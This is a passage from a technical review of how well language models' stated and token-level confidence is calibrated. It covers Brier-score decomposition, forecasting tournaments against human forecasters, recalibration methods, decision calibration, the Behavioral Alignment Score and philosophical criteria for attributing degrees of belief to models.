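Good calibration over a whole population can also hide errors for particular groups. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. The differences were smaller for most of the other models.

### Splitting the score of a forecast

A forecaster can get a good Brier score because the questions were easy, because its probabilities were calibrated, or because it distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) and *Foresight Arena* (2026) separate these with a formula that Murphy published in 1973:

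Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The formula groups forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened, so a lower value means better calibration. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, f, so a higher value means better discrimination. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which is the same for everyone forecasting the same questions.

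The "sorting" forecaster in the first section said 90% or 30% and was calibrated at both, and the events happened 60% of the time overall. This forecaster's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. The forecaster who always said 60% has no resolution and scores 0.24.

*CHAIN* (2026) gives one of the few published breakdowns of a Brier score improvement into calibration and discrimination. It compares a forecasting system with simply prompting a language model. The system lowered the Brier score from 0.253 to 0.202 and raised resolution, which measures discrimination, from 0.028 to 0.047. Better discrimination therefore accounts for about 0.019 of the 0.051 improvement, and better calibration for most of the rest.

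In Metaculus's tournament in late 2024, the best bot and a team of ten professional forecasters differed almost entirely in discrimination. Both appeared well calibrated, but the professionals' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 26 points for the bot. The bot combined forecasts from two models. It ran GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, discarded the two most extreme probabilities and averaged the rest. Its prompt included a warning about past overconfidence and a statement that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes.

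*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that leading models had Brier scores similar to those of prediction markets but lower calibration error. Because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, the markets were probably better at discriminating between events that happened and events that didn't.

### Newer tournaments

Forecasting systems have since become much more accurate. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of bots with ten professionals on 99 questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 means equal accuracy. This was up from −20.03 in the comparison from the second quarter of 2025.

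ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead of every model. By mid-2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to analyse their reasoning.

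Both results concern accuracy, and neither report gives a separate measure of calibration. Severe miscalibration would have lowered the scores, but the scores alone don't show how often events given an 80% probability happened.

### What averaging and later corrections add

Metaculus's own bots reason about a question and then state a percentage. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, the bots on its continuous leaderboard combine five such forecasts into one. If a model says 70% in all five runs, its average is 70%, whereas its sampling confidence would be 100% because every run favours Yes.

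Averaging the forecasts from several runs removes some of the random variation between them. Suppose three runs give 90%, 70% and 50%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.117. The averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though this gap in scores could be noise.

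An average of forecasts can be too cautious when the forecasters have different evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each moves to 70% after seeing independent evidence. Their combined evidence justifies 84%, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%. If both moved to 70% because they read the same article, 70% may be right.

Developers often correct such caution with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and can add another. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that fitting this correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016. It also describes a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it. The human crowd scored 0.0952, so the system beat the crowd only after Platt scaling, which its developers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts.

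A fixed correction can also make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%, on the average forecasts of a group of models. Their Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The probabilities a system gave to an event and its opposite also became less consistent with each other.

Some corrections also add new information. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), a separate calibrator that learned from outcomes and human forecasts lowered the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.146 to 0.125 and raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742. Rescaling alone could not have raised AUROC, so the calibrator must have added information. The improved calibration should therefore be credited to the combined system rather than to Claude's own judgment.

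### Training on resolved questions

Developers can instead train a model on questions whose outcomes they know. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model states a probability p and receives a reward of −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Unlike the Brier penalty for quiz answers, this reward needs no separate term for correctness, because the model cannot swap the event in the question for one that is easier to predict.

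*Do Your Own Research* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model that searches for evidence before forecasting. The model's expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 after training on about 2,100 questions. This was lower than the error of the commercial models compared, but its forecast probabilities still differed from observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average. The share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Its overall score of 0.254 (lower is better) was almost equal to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256.

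The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing this kind of training with an external calibrator that uses the same data, model and computing budget. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether training the model improves calibration more than correcting its output does.

### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent about to start a programming task can also forecast whether it will succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks that require changes across several files. One copy of a model attempted each task. Other copies, which could read files but not run the tests, stated the probability of success either before the attempt or after inspecting the finished code.

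| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after inspection | AUROC before attempt | AUROC after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve discrimination. Predictions made before the attempt discriminated slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures a reviewer who had earlier noticed why the task was hard.

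Claude's predictions during the attempt were no more reliable. Three quarters of the way through, its average predicted chance of success had fallen to 17%, below its actual success rate. The predictions had fallen by similar amounts on successes and failures, and their AUROC was 0.52, close to chance.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 without improving discrimination. Platt scaling of the ordinary predictions reduced the error to 0.01, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected predictions gave little information beyond the overall success rate of about a third. For Claude and Gemini, looking for bugs lowered predictions more on failures than on successes, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

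*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a study of open mathematical conjectures, also found severe overconfidence, but better discrimination. The model's average stated chance of success on 87 problems was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%). Its stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714. It solved two of the 42 problems it rated between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%.

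The Brier score of 0.351 can be split approximately, using the published groups of forecasts, into reliability (about 0.267), resolution (0.010) and uncertainty (0.093). Most of the score therefore comes from miscalibration. Forecasting 10.3% for every problem would have scored about 0.093, but only someone who already knew the success rate could have done so. Ranking the problems by forecast could still have helped a researcher decide which to try first.

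### What real outcomes add, and where the records are weak

A model that knows every answer on a quiz should be 100% sure of each one. A model that always claims near-certainty therefore becomes better calibrated as it learns more, even if it gets no better at expressing doubt. Learning more does not fix this overconfidence when events depend partly on chance. If each event in a set has a true chance of 70%, even a perfect forecaster should say 70% and will have an expected Brier score of 0.21. A model also cannot have memorised the answer to a question about the future if it forecasts before the outcome is known.

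Measuring calibration takes many resolved questions. In a group of 20 independent forecasts of 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a frequency of 60% or 80%. Even 99 questions make only about five such groups, and related questions provide less information than independent ones.

Researchers can test models on more questions by using past events, but the outcomes may be in the models' training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) restricts agents to documents published before the forecast date. It also requires that date to fall after the models' training data ends, because filtering search results cannot remove what a model learnt in training.

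*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) shows how much the choice of questions can affect scores. On 568 Metaculus questions, three models had Brier scores of 0.161 to 0.183, but on a "clean" subset of 414, their scores were about a third worse, at 0.212 to 0.248. The human community's score also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, so the subset was probably harder as well as less exposed to leaked outcomes. All three models tended to overestimate how likely events were, especially with forecasts between 30% and 70%.

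The choice of topics affects comparisons too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports concerns that many questions cover weather, sport and finance, where access to data can matter more than judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its objections can be checked. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and AI systems answer different questions, so comparing them requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. According to *The copier line*, the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions from prediction markets count as much towards their overall score as their 521 questions from data series.

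A system that can see a market price or a crowd forecast may copy it. Its probabilities would then be about as calibrated as the crowd's, regardless of how well it could forecast on its own. Metaculus tries to limit this by choosing questions with few close equivalents on other forecasting sites or in financial markets.

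## What calibration does and does not show about judgment

Judgment here means weighing evidence and choosing well under uncertainty. A doctor with good judgment sensibly estimates the likely diagnosis from the symptoms and picks a treatment that suits both the estimate and the harm of being wrong. Calibration covers only part of this, because a calibrated model may still overlook evidence that would separate its right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

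Calibration also doesn't determine what a model should do about its uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that standard scores do not distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity in the question. Missing knowledge calls for a search or more training, but they recommend abstaining when the question is ambiguous. Two models can both be calibrated at 50% even if one searches when that would help and the other guesses.

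### Which reading deserves the most weight

Token probabilities most directly reflect the evidence the model has absorbed. Base training corrected them against trillions of tokens of text, whereas most developers never train stated confidence against outcomes. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, they are also the only confidence signal that no one has to elicit or interpret. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, reward training pushed stated confidence to about 100% on every answer, but token probability still separated right answers from wrong ones.

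But closeness to the evidence does not show that a model has weighed it. A high token probability may reflect only a common misconception, and it also depends on how the question is worded. Keeling and Street observe that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", which ask about the same fact. Averaging over many wordings might help, but Keeling and Street would want a separate reason to think the average tracks a degree of belief.

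A model can state its confidence in any claim, including a prediction about next year, a colleague's diagnosis or an option it rejected. Other people and programs can also use this stated confidence, since they usually see only the model's text. The main objection is that the model may only be imitating calibrated people. Imitation is good enough for someone who only needs a usable number, as long as it works, but it may stop working on questions unlike those people have rated.

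Choices are worth measuring because they have consequences. A treatment can harm a patient regardless of how confident the model said it was in the diagnosis. However, a choice depends on preferences as well as beliefs. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient a follow-up question. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat the question as a burden on the user. These problems need different remedies, and the choice alone doesn't show which one is present.

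Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) also object, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, that researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. This objection is weaker now, because Smolin and Wilder later found that GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions followed the payoffs in the prompt fairly closely. It still applies to models that answer regardless of the penalty.

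A sceptic can reject all of these measures because each calibration score averages over questions that someone else selected. The tester has already decided what to ask, removed unclear cases and defined what counts as right, and these decisions are much of what judgment involves outside a test. The score also depends on the mix of questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but 0.705 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A test combining the two could produce almost any ECE in between, depending on the proportions.

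The choice of questions affects every test, though, and reporting the question sets separately removes much of the arbitrariness. Comparing calibration across the sets can also expose a failure of judgment. GPT-4o got 91% of the MedQA questions right and 21% of the SimpleQA questions. If nearly all of its calibration error on SimpleQA was overconfidence, its average stated confidence there was about 92%, roughly the same as on MedQA. In that case, it hardly lowered its confidence on questions that it usually got wrong. The sceptic is still right that ready-made questions can't test whether a model notices which question needs asking.

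### Equal calibration errors with unequal costs

Even on a fixed set of questions, the same calibration error can matter a lot or not at all. Suppose model A states 55% confidence on every question and gets 45% right, while model B states 95% and gets 85% right. Each model gains 1 point for a right answer, loses a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and abstains when its stated confidence is below a threshold.

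| | Model A: states 55%, right 45% | Model B: states 95%, right 85% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Answers, expects −0.1 | Answers, expects +0.7 |
| Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) | Abstains, scores 0 | Answers, expects −0.5 |

Model B scores higher than model A at the low penalty and lower at the high one, although both have the same ECE. Part of the difference comes from accuracy. Comparing each model with a calibrated version, which states its true success rate, isolates the effect of miscalibration. At a penalty of 1, a calibrated model A would state 45% and abstain, raising its score by 0.1 points per question, while a calibrated model B would answer as before. At a penalty of 9, a calibrated model B would gain 0.5 points per question, and model A's score would not change.

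Miscalibration changes a decision only when the threshold falls between the model's accuracy and its stated confidence. For model A, this happens at penalties between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the loss is at most 0.22 points per question. For model B, it happens at penalties between 5.7 and 19, and the loss can reach 2 points per question. Overconfidence of ten percentage points can lose more points near certainty because higher thresholds correspond to larger penalties.

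### Decision calibration

A user who trusts model B's 95% at a penalty of 9 expects to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points per question, but actually loses 0.5. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, define calibration by the absence of such gaps. They imagine a decision-maker who receives predicted probabilities and has a loss for each combination of outcome and action. Predictions are decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions when

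E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p))]

for every loss function ℓ in the set. Here p is the prediction, δ is a rule that turns predictions into actions, Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the predicted probabilities, and Y is the real outcome. The left side is the average loss the user can calculate in advance, and the right side is the average loss that occurs. The equality must hold for every rule δ that would be best under some loss function in the set.

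This guarantees that the user can calculate their average loss in advance from the predictions, and that they cannot reduce it by choosing as if they had a different loss function from the set. Neither guarantee holds for Model B when the penalty is 9. Its user would do better by acting as if the penalty were 30, because the threshold would then be 97% and they would reject every answer.

Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of a model's top answer is the same as decision calibration for tasks in which the user either accepts the answer or says "I don't know". This calibration is therefore enough for deciding when to abstain, but other decisions need more. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 60% chance of a harmless mole, 35% of another harmless condition and 5% of melanoma, while the true shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The top answer is perfectly calibrated, since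 it is right 60% of the time. But a doctor who treats patients only when the model puts the risk of melanoma above 10% would leave the whole group untreated, although a fifth of them have melanoma.

Calibrating the full set of probabilities would prevent this, but the data required can grow exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues' main result is that the data required grow only polynomially with the number of actions and categories if users choose among a limited number of actions. Their algorithm searches for a way to group the predictions by recommended action that gives groups with a large average error. It then corrects each group by its average error and repeats the process.

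Zhao and colleagues tested decision calibration on image classifiers. For skin-lesion images with seven categories and three possible actions, it narrowed the gap between predicted and actual losses and slightly reduced the actual losses. The benefits were smaller for everyday images with 1,000 categories. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation of the method, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that the exact version is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Extending the method to a language model's open-ended answers would also require a list of possible outcomes, which open-ended questions don't come with.

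Decision calibration's guarantees hold on average over a population, not for individual patients. A predictor that gives every patient the overall frequencies satisfies them, just as a forecaster that always predicts the base rate has an ECE of zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require that the correction does not increase the squared error. Decision calibration protects users from misleading numbers, but it does not show that each prediction is based on the evidence in that case.

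### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, developed a score for the answer-or-abstain decision. Instead of fixing one penalty, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages over users with different thresholds. A user with threshold t gains 1 from a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) from a wrong one and gets 0 from abstaining. The user accepts the answer if the model's stated confidence s is at least t. Giving equal weight to all thresholds between 0 and 1, the average result for one answer is

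s if the answer is right

s + ln(1 − s) if the answer is wrong

Under BAS, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.90, while a wrong answer scores −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. Model A would score 0.111 and model B 0.501, mostly because model B is more accurate. Overconfidence lowers model A's score by 0.010 and model B's by 0.065, compared with stating their true success rates. The loss is about six times as large for model B, although the two models have the same ECE.

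Weighting all thresholds equally is an assumption about users. It puts half the weight on penalties below 1 and only a tenth on penalties above 9. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues also tried weights that emphasise high thresholds. With the most cautious weights, GPT-4o's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from −5.06 to −13.61, but the three models they compared kept the same ranking on every question set.

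BAS also has no penalty for abstaining. A right answer stated with 1% confidence scores 0.01, while a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence scores −3.62. Log loss on the stated confidence penalises both equally. Having no penalty for abstaining suits a user who can easily look up the answer elsewhere, but not an emergency in which failing to decide could be as harmful as deciding wrongly.

A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence would score minus infinity. To avoid this, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, so the lowest score for an answer is about −8.2, still enough to cancel eight right answers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that a single error made with near certainty can dominate the whole score. The cap is somewhat arbitrary, since moving it to 0.99999 would lower the score for each wrong answer stated as certain by another 2.3 points.

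Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested twelve models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and several smaller open models. All twelve scored above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA. The last column below shows what a model would score if it gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | BAS | BAS with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
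| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 92.1% | 0.026 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, MedQA | 91.3% | 0.035 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phi-4, MedQA | 80.8% | 0.142 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o, AIME | 11.7% | 0.738 | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SimpleQA | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Medium, SimpleQA | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 | 0.02 |

Llama and Mistral had almost the same accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA, and their confidence ranked right and wrong answers about equally well. Llama's BAS was much worse because it gave near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers. In these data BAS mostly agreed with log loss, which also penalizes such errors heavily, so the main advantage of BAS over log loss is that its units correspond to a decision.

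A high BAS does not by itself show good judgment about when to answer. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on MedQA, the same as it would have scored by stating 91% confidence every time. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to score better, but part of that relation follows from the formula itself.

The correction experiment shows the same limitation. Isotonic regression, fitted on 1,000 other SimpleQA questions, raised Llama's BAS from −2.97 to 0.024 and cut its ECE to 0.015. Giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a BAS of 0.020. The other four models also scored within 0.01 of their constant-confidence scores. Recalibration stopped these models from misleading users, but left almost nothing to help users choose which answers to accept.

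BAS scores the model's stated confidence, not its behaviour, despite the name. The evaluator applies each threshold to that confidence, and the model is never told the penalty and never chooses whether to abstain. A model could score well on BAS and still answer every question under a stated penalty, as the models tested by Wang and colleagues tended to do.

### When a model may count as having degrees of belief

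These scores assess stated confidence as a number to use, whether or not it reflects anything the model believes. Saying that a model exercises judgment seems to require more, since judgment starts from the model's own estimate. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a network is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They wrote the criteria for representations that researchers decode from activations, so applying them to a model's outputs is a looser test.

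*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. For degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein ask for a good score under a proper scoring rule. They exclude disputed claims and future events because a researcher needs to know both the truth and that the model should know it. Base models' token probabilities do well when the models answer directly. Stated confidence does well on some exams and very badly on others. Choices do badly when a model keeps answering hard questions despite heavy penalties for errors.

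Accuracy alone can be misleading evidence that a classifier detects truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect true statements from a model's activations. Accuracy on common facts was above 80%, but fell to between 40% and 60% after they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The classifiers were detecting something that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth.

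This is why they also require *coherence*. Degrees of belief should approximately obey the laws of probability, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change them. Normalised token probabilities over a fixed list of options always add up to 1, but they change with the prompt. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, models' stated confidence in four mutually exclusive answers added up to far more than 100%. Choices are incoherent if no single probability fits them all.

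*Uniformity* requires the same method of decoding to work across subjects. Stated confidence has a uniform format, but GPT-4o's averaged about 92% on both MedQA and SimpleQA, while its accuracy was 91% on MedQA and 21% on SimpleQA. A reader would therefore have to interpret the same number differently on each. Token probabilities work much better for option letters than for open answers or for the last token of a reasoning trace. The choices of the GPT models that Pal and colleagues tested were consistent with the models' confidence when a user challenged them, but not when they had to bet. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that may become easier to meet as decoding methods improve.

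Finally, *use* requires the representation to guide what the model does in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers change its internal signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model recommends a newspaper instead, the signal was probably functioning as a belief. A token probability guides the choice of the next token by definition, but this doesn't show that it also guides decisions about risk. Yamin and colleagues see their tests of stated confidence as a practical version of this criterion, and the strongest models came close to passing. Choices alone cannot satisfy the criterion, because they are what a belief is supposed to explain.

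Keeling and Street are more doubtful about attributing confidence to language models at all. They argue that researchers who do so generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model's mental states. They find it plausible that such states exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Activations that predict whether a statement is true might represent a desire that happens to correlate with truth, rather than a belief. Even a belief-like state might only mark statements as true or false, without degrees of confidence. If models do have degrees of belief, the usual measurements may not track them.

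How much this matters depends on what a degree of belief is. Some philosophers take it to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, while others take it to be a number that summarises a consistent pattern of choices. The experiments of Yamin and colleagues and of Smolin and Wilder, which came after Keeling and Street wrote in 2024, support crediting some strong models with approximate degrees of belief in the second sense, at least in the tasks tested. They are only indirect evidence for degrees of belief in the first sense, because different internal processes could produce the same choices. A developer who wants an honest model can't leave the question open, because an honest report has to match something in the model, but a hospital that only wants reliable probabilities can.

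### What would make calibration evidence of judgment

Good calibration on a familiar set of questions is easy to obtain without judgment. GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, had an expected calibration error of 0.64 on SimpleQA. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues reduced it to 0.06 with a curve fitted on 50 answered questions. The curve contains no information about any particular question. Good calibration is evidence of judgment only if it comes with results that such shortcuts would not produce.

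One is discrimination. The model's score should clearly beat what it would earn by stating its average accuracy every time. The model should also discriminate between answers to the same question, not only between easy and hard questions.

A model's confidence should also be stable across wordings. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it will fail. A company that should act only when the chance of passing exceeds 60% would act on the first answer but not the second. Averages over many bills can hide this inconsistency because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A sensible forecaster may still change its estimate when a new wording carries new information.

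If a model's stated probabilities express its beliefs, its choices should depend on both those beliefs and the stakes. A higher penalty for wrong answers should therefore make it answer less often without changing the probabilities it states. Those probabilities should also contain the information about its uncertainty that the model uses to choose, as the sufficiency test requires. These results would be evidence against the idea that the model merely imitates the kind of number people write.

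The model should do all this on unfamiliar questions, such as those about events after its training data ends or subjects not used to fit its confidence. A learned habit of stating 70% in certain situations may fail on these questions, while an ability to weigh evidence should carry over at least in part. Researchers should choose the questions and the scoring before seeing the results, which also partly answers the sceptic's complaint about selection.

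A model that meets all four conditions could still be copying a good market forecast, in which case the judgment would be the traders'. Testers therefore also have to control which forecasts the model can see, or measure what the model adds to them.
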